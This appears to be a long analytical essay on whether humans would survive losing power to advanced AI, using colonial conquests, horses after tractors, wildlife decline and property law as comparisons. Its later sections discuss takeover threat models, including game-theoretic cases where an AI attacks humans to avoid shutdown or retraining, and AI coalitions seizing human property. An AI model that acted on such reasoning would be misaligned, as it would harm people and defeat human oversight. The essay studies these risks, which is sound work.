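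About 390,000 enslaved people were brought to the United States, and by 1860 the enslaved population had grown to nearly four million. Tobacco and cotton were less deadly to work on than sugar, and people in North America generally had more food and fewer tropical diseases. Congress banned imports from 1808, which left owners who wanted more workers reliant on births, but the ban is unlikely to be the main reason for the growth because the population was already growing before it. An owner who wants labour has a reason to keep up a workforce, but he will look after individual workers only if replacing them costs more than looking after them.

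In Peru the Spanish relied on native labour but still depleted it. From the 1570s a system called the mita required villages across a large part of the Andes to send about a seventh of their adult men to the mines in turn. Many died from accidents, dust or mercury poisoning, and many others fled their villages to avoid being sent. On Hispaniola, in the Caribbean, the Spanish forced the native Taíno to dig for gold and grow food. Estimates of the island's population in 1492 run from tens of thousands to over a million, but within about sixty years the Spanish still counted only a few hundred people there as Indians. The Spanish then brought in more Africans.

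*Extractive Labor*, an article comparing early colonial rule in Peru and the United States, asks why colonisers would destroy workers they depended on. It argues that elites used race to mark certain workers as disposable and profited by working them to death. It also argues that elites wanted above all to make their own superiority permanent, and that land and labour were both means to that end. This explains the waste of life in the mines better than Wolfe's division does. If it is right, people could not rely on staying employable to keep them safe.

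The Herero case supports both sides. In German South West Africa, now Namibia, the Herero rose against settlers who were taking their land and cattle. In October 1904 General Lothar von Trotha ordered his soldiers to shoot every Herero man they found within the German borders and to drive the women and children into the desert. The colony's governor, Theodor Leutwein, had already argued against destroying the Herero, because the colony needed them to raise cattle and do other work. Berlin withdrew the order after about two months, partly because of criticism from missionaries and politicians. The army then put the survivors into camps, rented many out as labourers, and worked or starved about half the prisoners to death.

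Leutwein's reasoning is what Wolfe would expect from somebody who wanted labour, and it may have helped save the Herero from complete destruction, though it did not save most of them. Usefulness also protected people more when their employers had more influence. Ranchers in California lost workers to vigilantes, and Leutwein, the governor, wanted Herero cattle herders but for months lost the argument to a general who wanted to end the war.

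### Is the division between land and labour too sharp?

Many historians think colonisers usually wanted both land and labour. Schayegh (2024), in *Settler colonial studies*, observes that Wolfe's followers insist on a distinction in principle between colonies that exploit people and colonies that replace them, but admit that the two overlap widely in practice. At a given moment, the two can look identical. In California in the 1850s, for example, settlers were killing and indenturing people from the same communities. Schayegh also objects to dividing everyone into settlers and natives, because each side had internal conflicts and because other groups, such as the Indian workers in Fiji, changed how the two sides dealt with each other.

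Wolfe himself moved some way towards this view in a later essay, *The Settler Complex*, where he accepts that settlers depended on the work of others. He points out that the land they seized already had value because the inhabitants had cleared, planted or built on it. But settlers could benefit from that past work without needing the people who had done it. The same might be true of an AI that had learned from human writing and ran on power stations that people had built.

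Davies (2023), in *The World Turned Outside In*, thinks Wolfe built a general theory on one Australian model that didn't fit even Australia very well. Cattle stations in the north relied on Aboriginal stockmen well into the twentieth century. In 1966 one group, the Gurindji, went on strike for equal pay. From the end of 1968, employers had to pay Aboriginal stockmen the same as white ones. Many stations then dismissed them, and whole families had to move to poor camps and towns. Many communities still suffer from the effects, but welfare payments kept people alive, and the Aboriginal population has grown quickly since then. Losing their usefulness was much less dangerous for them than it would have been a century earlier, because they had recently gained the vote and lived in a rich country that cared about its reputation.

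Wolfe reasoned that natives whom nobody needs as workers cannot hurt the colonists by refusing to work, so they have only "ideology" left, meaning arguments about justice and identity. Davies replies that people with no labour to withhold can still have other sources of power. The Māori used trenches, treaties and votes. This reply is weaker when applied to AI, because a sufficiently advanced AI could take away those other sources too. If it did, Wolfe's conclusion might describe humans better than it described Aboriginal Australians.

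### Which cases do people remember?

Famous conquests are a poor sample for judging how often conquered people survive. Massacres and vanished tribes attract books and films, while hardly anybody writes about places where the new rulers collected rent and left people alone. Most conquests were probably more like that. But conquerors usually wanted taxes, so those conquests are weak evidence of what happened to people their conquerors had no use for.

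The way Wolfe's field defines a settler colony adds another bias. Schayegh points out that scholars in the field generally count a place as one only if the settlers became a majority and gained independence, as in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Choosing cases by that outcome makes replacement look more inevitable than it was. In Algeria, French settlers took much of the best land but remained a minority, and nearly all of them left in 1962. In Kenya, most white settlers also left or sold their farms. Settlers in both countries relied heavily on local workers, so these cases can be read as support for Wolfe, but they show that settlers who come for land do not always replace the people living there.

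People have also declared groups extinct that still had living members. Newspapers called Truganini the last Tasmanian when she died in 1876, although hundreds of people of Aboriginal descent were living on nearby islands. *A Structure, Not an Event*, an essay on how scholars use Wolfe's work, argues that writing about settlers without engaging with living indigenous peoples can itself become a way of eliminating them.

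The record is also biased in the other direction, because a small people that died out completely left nobody to tell its story or bring a claim to court, and some must have disappeared without any outsider recording their name. The Beothuk of Newfoundland, one of the better-documented cases, numbered perhaps 500 to 2,000 when Europeans arrived. European fishermen and settlers gradually took over the coast, and the Beothuk mostly retreated inland, where there was less to eat. Hunger, tuberculosis and attacks by settlers reduced their numbers, and the last known Beothuk, Shanawdithit, died in 1829, though some Mi'kmaq families say they have Beothuk ancestors. Nobody appears to have planned their extinction, but they lost access to the food they needed, much as people might if machines took over the land.

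Nobody can therefore take a survival rate directly from the historical cases. The claim that most conquered peoples survived may well be true and still be badly misleading about individuals. A people that loses nine in ten of its members and later recovers counts as a survivor, even though the conquest was a catastrophe for nearly everyone who lived through it.

### How powerless were they?

The Moriori were probably the most defenceless of the eight peoples. They lived on the Chatham Islands, about 800 kilometres east of New Zealand, and had for centuries followed a law against killing. In 1835 about 900 Māori from two tribes arrived with guns on a European ship. The Moriori met and decided to keep their law. The invaders killed around 300 of them and enslaved the rest. The killing went far beyond what the invaders needed for their safety, since the Moriori had made clear that they would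 not fight. By 1862 only 101 Moriori were alive. The New Zealand government ended their slavery in 1863.

Even the Moriori had some value as slaves, and an outside government eventually freed them. Other conquered peoples had more support. Missionaries and members of the German parliament spoke up for the Herero, the governor supported the Fijian chiefs, and some Māori had the support of the army they were fighting for. Even in California, where state and federal authorities mostly supported the killers, some ranchers hid their workers. None of these cases shows what happens to people who are of no use to their conquerors, have no allies among them or elsewhere, cannot resist, and have no conqueror who cares about them. Statistical studies of mass killing don't show this either.

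In some ways, conquest looks more dangerous than losing power to AI might be. Epidemics killed more people than anything else in most of these cases, and nobody at the time could have stopped them. An AI could release a disease on purpose, but it wouldn't bring one by accident as sailors did. Many settlers also believed the people they were replacing were an inferior race, and an AI need not share that belief.

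In other ways, conquest looks safer than losing power to AI. Conquered people could learn the conquerors' language, convert to their religion and marry into their families, which is how many Tasmanian and Taíno lines survived. Humans and machines would not have children together, so people could not escape by joining the group that replaced them. Rivalries between empires also helped the conquered. Schayegh attributes the gains that indigenous peoples made after the 1950s to growing populations that moved into cities, jobs and trade unions, to better political organisation, and to liberal governments that did not want to look bad during the Cold War. An AI that did all the work and had no rivals would remove most of these protections.

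The settlers also left some land alone. In 1921 the Māori were still a large share of the population in Northland and on the East Coast, where, as Pool and Kukutai explain, poor soil or bad roads had kept Europeans away. In the Hokianga district, Māori still outnumbered Europeans. Many of California's survivors likewise lived in mountains that had little gold and no good farmland. People with little power could live in these places because the settlers wanted land for much the same things as they did, such as crops and pasture, and had no use for land that grew neither. An industry run by machines might have a use for nearly all land, since solar panels, for example, don't need good soil.

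## What does the fate of other species show?

European settlers and the people they displaced belonged to the same species, but an advanced AI might be as far ahead of humans as humans are of horses or chimpanzees. Writers on AI risk therefore more often compare humans with animals. Both sides can find evidence in what has happened to other species. People have wiped out many species and left others with small populations, but most species are still alive, including some that people find useless or dangerous.

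### Horses after the tractor

Horses are the clearest case of a population whose work machines took over. Olmstead and Rhode (2001) report in *Reshaping the Landscape* that the number of horses and mules on American farms peaked at 26.7 million in 1918 and fell below 3 million by 1960, while the number of tractors rose above 4.5 million. The number of horses outside farms fell faster, from about 2.1 million in 1920 to 380,000 in 1925.

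Most of the fall in horse numbers happened because breeders produced fewer foals. After inflation, a grown horse was worth less than half as much in 1925 as in 1915, so raising one became a poor investment. By about 1930, breeders were producing only half of the 1.3 million foals a year needed to keep numbers steady. The animals' average age rose from about 9 years in 1923 to more than 12 in 1935. Many farmers kept their old horses after buying a tractor, partly because they were fond of them.

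By 1940, the number of horses and mules had already fallen by nearly half with little slaughter. Slaughter became more important later. *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959) gives yearly figures for plants under federal inspection. In 1940 these plants killed about 19,000 horses and mules, equal to 6 per cent of that year's fall in numbers. From 1948 to 1958 the proportion averaged about 40 per cent, and most of the meat went into dog and cat food. In total, the plants killed about 3.4 million animals between 1940 and 1958.

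Horse breeding collapsed well before horses stopped being useful. Horses and their feed became so cheap that many farmers kept using the animals they had, and in 1930 horses and mules still supplied 60 per cent of the pulling power on farms. But since the mid-1920s they had usually made up less than a third of the new power farmers invested in. If people followed the same pattern, employers and governments might stop paying for education and training while most adults still had jobs.

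Horses also lost the land that fed them. In 1915 American horses and mules ate the crops from 93 million acres, nearly the area of Montana. By 1960 they needed only 5 million, and farmers used the rest to feed people and other livestock.

Horse numbers then partly recovered, because people enjoy riding. Kilby (2007), in *The Demographics of the U.S. Equine Population*, puts the low point in the 1950s and thinks the best estimate for 2003 is 9.2 million horses. Other surveys from around then found closer to 5 million. Of the 9.2 million, US Equestrian lists 3.9 million for recreation, 2.7 million for showing and 0.8 million for racing. The official count for 1960 missed many horses kept for pleasure, so the recovery was probably smaller than it looks.

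A population that people keep out of affection also depends on those people having money to spare. New registrations in the main American breeds fell by 55 per cent between 2001 and 2022, with a sharp drop after the 2008 financial crisis (American Horse Council Foundation, *2023 Economic Impact Study of the Maryland Horse Industry*, 2024). The total number of horses fell from 7.2 million in 2017 to 6.6 million in 2023 (American Horse Publications, *Results from the 2023 National Equine Economic Impact Study Released*), leaving the population at about a quarter of its peak.

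Congress protected wild horses in the American West in 1971, but they live on terms that people set. The government limits their numbers, removes the surplus and gives some of them birth control. Kilby reports that the programme cost $39.6 million in 2005, about half of it for caring for captive horses. A December 2004 law tried to reduce that expense by letting the government sell horses that nobody would adopt, with no restriction on what the buyers did with them.

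Horses declined without anyone wanting to exterminate them, but only because people controlled their breeding. Humans decide whether to have children, so an AI that lost interest in humans would not cause the same decline. A closer parallel would be the humane elite Kaczynski imagined, which deliberately lowers the birth rate. People might also choose to have fewer children, as they already do in more than half the world's countries, though a shrinking population can still be far from extinction.

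### How much wildlife is left?

Wild mammals make up about 5 per cent of the weight of all living mammals, according to Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world’s mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025). Humans account for 36 per cent, and livestock and pets for 59 per cent. Farmed pigs alone weigh as much as all whales, seals and other marine mammals combined. Poultry probably outweigh wild birds, although estimates for wild birds range from 5 to 24 million tonnes.

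*The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (Greenspoon et al., 2025) estimates that wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes in the 1850s, roughly as much as humans and their animals combined. Wild mammals now weigh about 60 million tonnes, while humans and their animals weigh about 1,100 million, according to the Weizmann Institute, where the study's lead author works. Wild mammals declined even though the total weight of mammals on Earth grew greatly. People used fossil fuels, fertiliser and better crops to produce more food, but almost all of it went to themselves and their livestock. This is some evidence that people could go hungry in a very productive machine economy.

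The total weight of the world's marine mammals has fallen by about 70 per cent since the 1850s, but only about 2 per cent of their species have died out. A species, like a conquered people, can survive the death of most of its members.

Biologists disagree about the exact figures. In *Reply to Santini et al*, Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) defend their estimate that all wild land mammals together weigh only about 20 million tonnes. Their critics' method gave 55 million tonnes for just 158 species, which they consider implausible. Even if the higher figure were right, wild mammals would probably still make up less than a tenth of the total mass of mammals. *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* points out that estimates for the time before humans spread across the world are much weaker, so the common claim that wild mammals have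 declined by 85 per cent over 100,000 years is very rough.

### Hunting, habitat loss and eradication

*Circling the drain* reports that just under 700 vertebrate species have been recorded as extinct, or extinct in the wild, over about 520 years. Scientists have described roughly 70,000 vertebrate species, so the recorded loss is about 1 per cent. The true number of extinctions is certainly higher, especially among insects and other small animals that nobody was studying.

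Hunters usually kill animals for something valuable, such as meat or oil. Sailors and fur traders ate Steller's sea cow, a huge relative of the manatee, to extinction within about 27 years of its discovery in 1741. Whalers killed nearly three million whales in the twentieth century. Milo (2025) estimates that industrial fishing and whaling have halved the movement of marine animals since 1850, measured by weight and distance. An AI would have little reason to hunt people, so these examples probably overstate the danger to humans.

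Habitat loss is closer to what people might face. *Livestock–wildlife interactions* attributes the worldwide decline in biodiversity mainly to changes in land use and other human impacts, and notes that livestock take up more than a quarter of the Earth's land. The Xerces blue, a butterfly that lived on San Francisco's sand dunes, died out in the early 1940s after the city built over most of the dunes, though nobody was hostile to the butterfly. People have also caused many extinctions on islands by accidentally bringing rats, or by bringing cats that then ran wild.

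Deliberate eradication is much rarer and has often targeted predators that killed livestock. Settlers in the Falkland Islands shot and poisoned the local wolf until it died out in the 1870s. The Tasmanian government paid more than 2,000 bounties for thylacines, striped marsupial predators, between 1888 and 1909, and the last known thylacine died in a zoo in 1936. Disease and habitat loss may also have contributed to the thylacine's extinction.

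People have failed to eradicate many animals they would like to be rid of. Rats have survived centuries of traps and poison because they breed quickly, eat almost anything and live nearly everywhere. Humans also live nearly everywhere and can adapt better than rats, but they are large, need a lot of food and take many years to grow up. In those ways they are more like the animals people have wiped out most easily.

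### Which species do well?

Animals that are useful to humans can become extremely numerous, but their value as a group does little to protect each individual, as was also true of enslaved people. Cattle make up about 38 per cent of the weight of all mammals, while their wild ancestor, the aurochs, died out in 1627. Beekeepers look after around 100 million hives of honeybees. But farmers usually kill a chicken raised for meat at about six weeks old, although it could live for years, and many dairy farms have little use for male calves.

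Other species do well because people mostly leave them alone or happen to create good conditions for them. Ten species, four of them deer, make up about 40 per cent of the weight of wild land mammals, according to Scientific American. Wild boar have benefited because people drove out the wolves that ate them. Deer and boar can live beside farms and in small woods, whereas species that need large areas of undisturbed forest have usually declined.

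People also make sacrifices to protect some animals. Our World in Data mentions practical reasons for protecting wild species, such as bats eating pests, but also the view that species are valuable in themselves. Rangers have died guarding mountain gorillas, whose numbers have risen from about 600 in the 1980s to more than 1,000. The gorillas also bring in money, since Rwanda charges most foreign tourists $1,500 for an hour with a gorilla family. Orangutans have had less protection, and Borneo lost more than 100,000 of them between 1999 and 2015, mainly to hunting and forest clearance.

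Whales are evidence against the claim that usefulness keeps a population alive. They were in the greatest danger when people wanted their oil and meat. By the time a worldwide ban on commercial whaling took effect in 1986, cheaper oils had replaced whale oil, and most countries had little to lose by agreeing. Some humpback populations have since recovered well, though Antarctic blue whales remain at a small fraction of their original number. Whales probably benefited greatly from no longer being useful to people. They also live where people don't, so protecting them did not require anyone to give up farmland.

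A few people who care can sometimes save a species. Père David's deer had disappeared from China by the early twentieth century, but the Duke of Bedford had gathered 18 of them on his estate in England. There are now thousands, all descended from that herd. This worked because power was spread among many people, and one of them cared about the deer. A world with many powerful AI systems might likewise contain a few that cared about humans, while a single AI in charge of everything might not.

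### Do unequal species usually leave each other alone?

Some people draw a hopeful conclusion from the animal record. They argue that when species have conflicting interests, even very unequal ones, they usually settle into one of three relationships:

- In mutualism, both sides benefit, as humans and honeybees do.
- In conflict avoidance, each side finds it cheaper to stay away than to fight. Swimmers avoid jellyfish, for example, and nobody tries to exterminate them.
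- In indifference, the stronger side pays the weaker one no attention, as people ignore most plankton.

On this view, an AI far more capable than people would not necessarily be more dangerous to them. Greater ability would make extermination easier, but also cooperation and avoidance. People might cooperate with ants if they could talk to them, since ants can get into spaces that people cannot reach, and an AI could talk to people. Without some reason to think that killing becomes more attractive relative to the alternatives, humans should expect the same mix of outcomes as other species.

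Only about 1 per cent of known vertebrate species have died out in the last five centuries, which supports this argument if every species counts equally. But most of the surviving species are small, or live where people rarely go. Humans are large and occupy land with many other uses, so the fate of large land animals is a better guide. Australia had lost more than two thirds of its large kinds of mammal by about 40,000 years ago, and the Americas lost a similar share towards the end of the last ice age, more than 10,000 years ago. Most of these losses came after people arrived, although scientists disagree about how much people and the climate each contributed. The large mammals that survived have since lost much of their range.

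Indifference can also lead to very different outcomes. People were indifferent both to plankton, which survive, and to the Xerces blue, a butterfly that went extinct. Those who make the argument accept that human activity has devastated many rainforest species through the same indifference. Whether humans could live safely beside an indifferent AI would depend on what it wanted to do with the planet, which can't be predicted from the classification.

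The claim about greater ability also does not fit the last two centuries very well. As people became more capable, they used more land and energy, and the total weight of wild mammals fell by about 70 per cent. Technology made it easier to leave animals alone, for example by replacing whale oil, but it also made it profitable to farm and log places that earlier people could not use. Population growth explains much of the damage, so an AI that had limited aims and did not expand might behave quite differently. Conservationists consider more than a quarter of the species they have assessed to be threatened, so some species that look safe today may also be heading for extinction.

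### How humans differ from other animals

Humans have several advantages that no other animal had. They can bargain, make threats and understand what is happening to them early enough to respond. They can also own property. If horses had owned the 93 million acres that fed them, tractors could have made them rich. Most importantly, humans are building the systems that might replace them and can try to shape what those systems value. These advantages matter most before people lose power, because bargaining and property are worth much less to someone who cannot enforce an agreement.

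In other ways the comparison is too favorable to AI. People need insects to pollinate crops, forests to protect water supplies and a climate they can live in, so they have selfish reasons to stop before they destroy everything. An AI that could run on machines alone might not need a living planet. People are also mammals, and they readily become attached to other mammals, especially ones with big eyes and young that need care. Horses, gorillas and whales have benefited from these feelings, which evolved long before conservation. An AI would not inherit them, though it might learn something like them from people.

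Conservation usually aims to save a species and can succeed with very few animals. If an AI treated people as people treat mountain gorillas, it might consider a thousand healthy humans in a well-run reserve a success. Humanity would survive, but its population would have fallen by more than 99.9999 per cent as people died without being replaced.

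## Would law and property protect people who cannot defend themselves?

Humans, unlike animals, can own property. A retired person may have no skills that anyone would pay for and no way to fight off a burglar, but can still live for decades on savings because courts and police protect them. People who had lost their economic and military power to AI might live the same way, if AI systems kept the legal system running for their own reasons.

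### Why AI systems might want law

In a 2009 blog post, the economist Robin Hanson compares living among vastly more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. Foresight Institute's *Prefer Law To Values* reproduces the main passage. Retirees have little work to offer, so they care mostly about whether the locals obey the law and respect their property. Hanson argues that people should likewise care more about whether robots are law-abiding than about what robots want. In a very rich world, he reasons, even modest savings should buy people a comfortable place to live. But he adds the condition that robots "use the same law to keep the peace among themselves" as they use with people.

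Law and property might protect humans because robbing them would set a precedent that could also threaten AIs. Suppose there are many AI systems with different goals, and none is strong enough to defeat all the others. They need some way to settle disputes and protect what each of them owns. If they robbed humans, every AI would learn that the group robs members who cannot defend themselves. Each would have a selfish reason to object, since it might be in that position one day.

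Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, adds that those who compromise usually lose less than those who fight. An attempt to take over the world might fail, and it would set an AI against other AI systems as well as people. An AI that was better than people at almost everything could get extremely rich by selling its work, so Barnett thinks it would have about as much reason to rob humans as Jeff Bezos has to rob a minimum-wage worker.

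Barnett uses the elderly as an example of how precedent works. A government could probably confiscate the savings of everyone over 80, but younger people would then wonder whether they were next. AI systems might reason similarly, because newer systems will make each of them obsolete too. They might see humans as an earlier generation in the same series and defend a rule that lets obsolete generations keep their property.

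The comparison is weaker than it looks, because younger people expect to be 80 one day and no AI will become human. AI systems could get the security they wanted from a rule that protected only obsolete AI systems. Critics of Barnett also argue that AI systems could agree to divide human property among themselves, or obey the law only until they were strong enough to ignore it. Barnett doubts they would form a single bloc, since their goals would differ from one another's as well as from people's. That is plausible, but AI systems with different goals could still agree to take human property.

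### Trading with an AI instead of fighting it

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), law professor Salib and philosopher Goldstein want to bring AI systems under the law while the systems are still roughly as capable as people. An AI system is currently the property of the company that made it. If its goals differ from the company's, the company has good reason to shut it down or retrain it, and the government would help the company if the AI resisted. The AI then has a reason to disable humans first. Salib and Goldstein represent this situation with made-up payoffs, where a higher number is better.

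| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | AI 1,000, humans 1,000 | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI leaves humans alone** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | AI 3,000, humans 3,000 |

An attack here means trying to disempower or destroy the other side permanently. If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by not attacking. If humans don't attack, the AI gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by not attacking. So the AI does better by attacking whatever humans do, and the same is true for humans. In this prisoner's dilemma, both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have got 3,000 if neither had attacked.

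Threatening to punish the AI would hardly help, because it already expects humans to shut it down. Humans could instead promise not to delete it, while still making it work for them. In Salib and Goldstein's example, the AI then gets 1,500 from obeying and humans get 3,500. This is enough to keep the peace, because the AI would get only 1,000 from rebelling and humans only 3,000 from leaving it alone. But this works only if there is more than 4,000 to divide. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no promise of this kind could satisfy both sides. Keeping the promise would also require humans to give something up, so the AI would have reason to suspect that they would later break it.

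Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damage, as companies already can. Courts could then enforce millions of small contracts between humans and AIs, although they could not enforce a contract not to destroy each other, because the victim's courts would no longer exist. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time to use for its own goals. It would need property rights to keep what it earned, and the right to sue so that nobody could force it into a deal by threatening to damage it.

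In the model, each side gains 3 from each of these deals. After 1,667 deals, each side has earned 5,001, more than it could have gained from a successful attack. An attack would also have ended the trading, so both sides do better by keeping their contracts.

In the model, contracts make peace worth more than attacking only if the other side is peaceful. A side that expects an attack still gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back, so mutual attack remains a stable outcome, though no longer a certain one. Besides contract rights, peace would require each side to trust that the other preferred trade.

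Salib and Goldstein also leave out that most people value later gains less than present ones. They write that including this would generally just mean more deals were needed, but that holds only if the parties are very patient. If each deal were worth 0.1 per cent less than the one before it, an endless series would be worth 3,000, which is still less than attacking would gain. The amount of trade in a year matters more than the number of deals. An AI that valued next year's income at 95 per cent of this year's, as in the earlier example of war, would do better by trading with people only if it gained more than 250 a year from it, which is 5 per cent of what it could win by attacking.

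Human groups that trade seem to fight less. Salib and Goldstein cite research finding less religious violence in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other. They also cite an experiment in which Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. In both cases, though, each group had something the other wanted.

Salib and Goldstein accept that contract rights would not protect people once they had nothing to offer. Humans could sell their land and other resources only once, and after that they would have to sell their work. Even if AI systems were better at everything, they might still hire people if they were short of computer chips, paying them in food and energy to do jobs that would otherwise use chips. If AI systems were short of energy, they would be competing with people for it, and an AI would do better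 to take the power supply and let humans "starve in the dark".

Their proposal is also aimed at AI systems of moderate power. They think a system strong enough to be sure of beating humanity might need nothing from people and risk nothing by attacking. Contracts could still matter a great deal if they kept the peace long enough for people to arrange other protection. But a population that had already lost its power would need somebody to protect it even though they gained nothing by trading with it.

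Salib and Goldstein point out that foreign companies and immigrants who cannot vote still have secure contracts and property in most countries. This is good evidence that people can keep legal rights without political power. Salib and Goldstein argue that heavy taxes would drive away the benefits of dealing with foreigners, so this protection again depends largely on foreigners being useful.

### Would AI systems fear being next?

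Salib and Goldstein treat all AI systems as a single player, so no AI in their model worries about what another will do. The precedent argument is about that worry. *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2008) offers a model for testing the argument. The model was built to explain who ends up in power, and who gets purged, in places where nobody can make binding promises.

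Each party in the model has a fixed amount of power. A coalition can take control if it has more than half the power of everyone present. Its members then divide all the resources in proportion to their power, and everyone else gets nothing. A coalition is self-enforcing if no smaller self-enforcing group inside it could throw out the rest. If several self-enforcing coalitions could take control, the one with the least total power does, because its members get the largest shares.

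Suppose three parties have power 3, 4 and 5. Any two of them have a majority and could throw out the third. But if 4 and 5 threw out 3, then 5 would have more than half of the remaining 9 and could throw out 4. The same is true of the other pairs, because the stronger member always has more than half of the pair's power. So nobody starts, and all three stay. This is the outcome that supporters of the precedent argument hope for. The party with power 3 could not defend itself against the other two, but it survives because each of them needs it there.

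Now add a fourth party. The result depends on which groups of three would hold together.

| Coalition | If the fourth party has power 0.5 | If the fourth party has power 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth party, 3 and 4 | Fails, because 4 is more than half of 7.5 | Holds, because 4 is less than half of 8.5 |
| Fourth party, 3 and 5 | Fails, because 5 is more than half of 8.5 | Fails, because 5 is more than half of 9.5 |
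| Fourth party, 4 and 5 | Fails, because 5 is more than half of 9.5 | Holds, because 5 is less than half of 10.5 |
| 3, 4 and 5 | Holds | Holds |

Each group described here has a majority of the total power. If a fourth party with power 0.5 joins, only the original three hold together, so they drop the newcomer and share everything. If the fourth party has power 1.5, three different groups could hold together. The group with the least total power consists of the newcomer and the parties with power 3 and 4, so those two keep the weak newcomer and throw out the strongest party.

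The weak newcomer survives in the second case because its power can decide which side is stronger. Party 3 is safe with party 4 only if 3 and the newcomer are together stronger than 4, so the newcomer needs a power of more than 1. A weaker newcomer makes no difference to anyone's safety. Parties 3, 4 and 5 can rob it without fear of being next, because the balance of power among the three protects them, and removing the newcomer doesn't change that balance.

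The same is true with any number of parties. Adding newcomers never changes who rules if their combined power is small enough. Eight billion people would be no safer than one person if together they could not change which AI systems ruled. But people who still held a modest share of the world's power might be valuable allies to a weaker AI threatened by a stronger one. That would be a reason to keep some power, although it would not help people who have none.

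The model leaves out several things that could help powerless people. Its parties know exactly how strong everyone is. If real AI systems were unsure, a fairly weak one might defend human property because it could not tell whether it would be robbed too. The model also assumes that throwing someone out wastes almost no resources. In the first case, the original three raise their combined share of the resources from 96 to 100 per cent by dropping the weak party. If doing so destroyed more than 4 per cent of all the resources, they would all be better off leaving it alone.

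### Laws that protected only some people

Many legal systems have robbed one group while staying reliable for everyone else. American settlers had secure farms on land that their government had taken from its inhabitants. In 1823 the US Supreme Court ruled that Native Americans could occupy their land but could not sell it to private buyers. In 1832 it ruled that Georgia had no authority over Cherokee territory. Georgia ignored the ruling and gave the land to its white citizens by lottery, and the army removed most of the Cherokee in 1838. The lottery winners' titles were valid, and European investors kept investing in American land and railways.

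The settlers had little reason to take the Cherokee's losses as a warning, because the law put the Cherokee in a different category. The Cherokee had a written constitution and a newspaper, and they won their case in the US Supreme Court. They still lost their land, because the people who controlled the army did not enforce the judgment.

Seizing one group's property has sometimes damaged the rest of an economy. Salib and Goldstein quote a historian's account of the Portuguese Inquisition, which seized the assets of rich merchants with Jewish ancestors. Foreign merchants could not recover their loans once a debtor was in prison, so they became reluctant to trade with any Portuguese merchant. From 2000, Zimbabwe's government supported the seizure of about 4,000 farms from white owners. The farms had secured bank loans, and their loss contributed to a collapse in which the economy shrank by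 roughly 40 per cent.

The harm in these cases did spread to other people, which supports the precedent argument, but it did not stop the seizures. The Inquisition had considerable independence from the king and kept the money it took, while merchants and ordinary people bore most of the harm. Zimbabwe's president stayed in power until 2017. The victims were also productive and had debts and contracts with many other people. Dispossessing humans who lived quietly on savings would disrupt an AI economy much less.

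### Aristocrats, kings and samurai

Some groups have lost power but kept their lives, and often their money. Duvenaud, a computer scientist who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, discussed the English aristocracy with the podcast host Rob Wiblin in 2025. Before the Industrial Revolution, the aristocrats owned most of the land and had all the political connections. They could see the new industries growing, but most of the new wealth went to other people. Duvenaud also mentioned the monarchy, which went from enormous power to a largely ceremonial role. He offered both examples as warnings that even people who own nearly everything can lose their place in a growing economy, but they are rather encouraging about survival.

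Duvenaud's impression is that the aristocrats ended up slightly poorer in absolute terms. That is probably true of many families, but the decline was slow. Landowners were still among the richest people in Britain in the 1870s, partly because industry needed their coal and cities needed their land. Then cheap American grain reduced farm rents, and Parliament raised the top rate of tax on inheritances from 8 per cent in 1894 to 80 per cent in 1949. Many families had to sell their estates, but nobody drove them out of the country. The Duke of Westminster still has a fortune of around 10 billion pounds, mainly because his ancestors owned the land that became Mayfair and Belgravia.

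Several things protected British aristocrats as they lost power. The loss was slow, and until 1911 they could block most laws in the House of Lords. Factory owners wanted secure property and inheritance for themselves, so a law confiscating a duke's land would have alarmed them too. The line between the two groups also blurred. Industrialists bought country houses and titles, and aristocrats invested in railways and married bankers' daughters, so by the time dukes had little power left, the richest business families were their relatives.

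Kings who lost power shared their position with fewer people, and more of them fared badly. In 1760 George III gave up the income from the Crown's lands in return for a fixed yearly payment from Parliament, and the royal family still receives a version of it. In Russia the Bolsheviks took the nobility's land in 1917. In 1918 they shot the deposed tsar with his wife and children as anti-Bolshevik forces, which might have used him as a figurehead, were approaching. A group that once ruled can be dangerous even when it is powerless, because others may fight in its name. Similarly, a rebellious AI might claim to be restoring power to humans.

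Japan's samurai are perhaps the closest comparison to people living on an income they no longer earn. They and their families were about 5 per cent of the population, and most lived on hereditary payments for military service. In 1873 the new government introduced conscription, so it no longer needed them as soldiers, while paying them took up about a third of its budget. It could have stopped the payments, but instead it let samurai exchange them for government bonds, and in 1876 it made the exchange compulsory. Most samurai received much less than before, and inflation soon reduced the value of what they got. Some rebelled in 1877, and the conscript army defeated them. Many became poor, but others found work as officials, teachers, policemen or businessmen.

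The government that did this to the samurai consisted largely of former samurai, who had friends and relatives among the people they were cutting off and had reason to fear a revolt. The former warriors could also get jobs. Humans who had lost power to AI would have none of these advantages. They might share the main advantage of the aristocrats, who owned a great deal at the start and held it under the same property law that made the newcomers rich. That would help only if AI systems held property under that law, either in their own right or on behalf of people who still had influence.

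### When would the law hold?

The Cherokee's experience suggests that legal protection depends on who enforces the law. Human judges could not enforce a ruling against AI systems that controlled the police and the army, so other AI systems would have to do it. Hanson's condition that they use one law for everybody might fail simply because AI systems that made thousands of deals a second would not wait months for a human court. They might develop faster ways to settle disputes, such as inspecting each other's code, and stop using human law among themselves. They could then neglect or abolish human law without risking anything they relied on.

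The precedent argument needs several AI systems that are independent and fairly evenly matched. If the systems were all copies of one AI with the same goals, they might need no law among themselves. Salib and Goldstein think it plausible that the first AI with human-level abilities would act as a single decision-maker in this way. People could also build AI enforcers that cared about upholding human rights for its own sake, but then the AI's values would protect people, and the law would only describe that protection.

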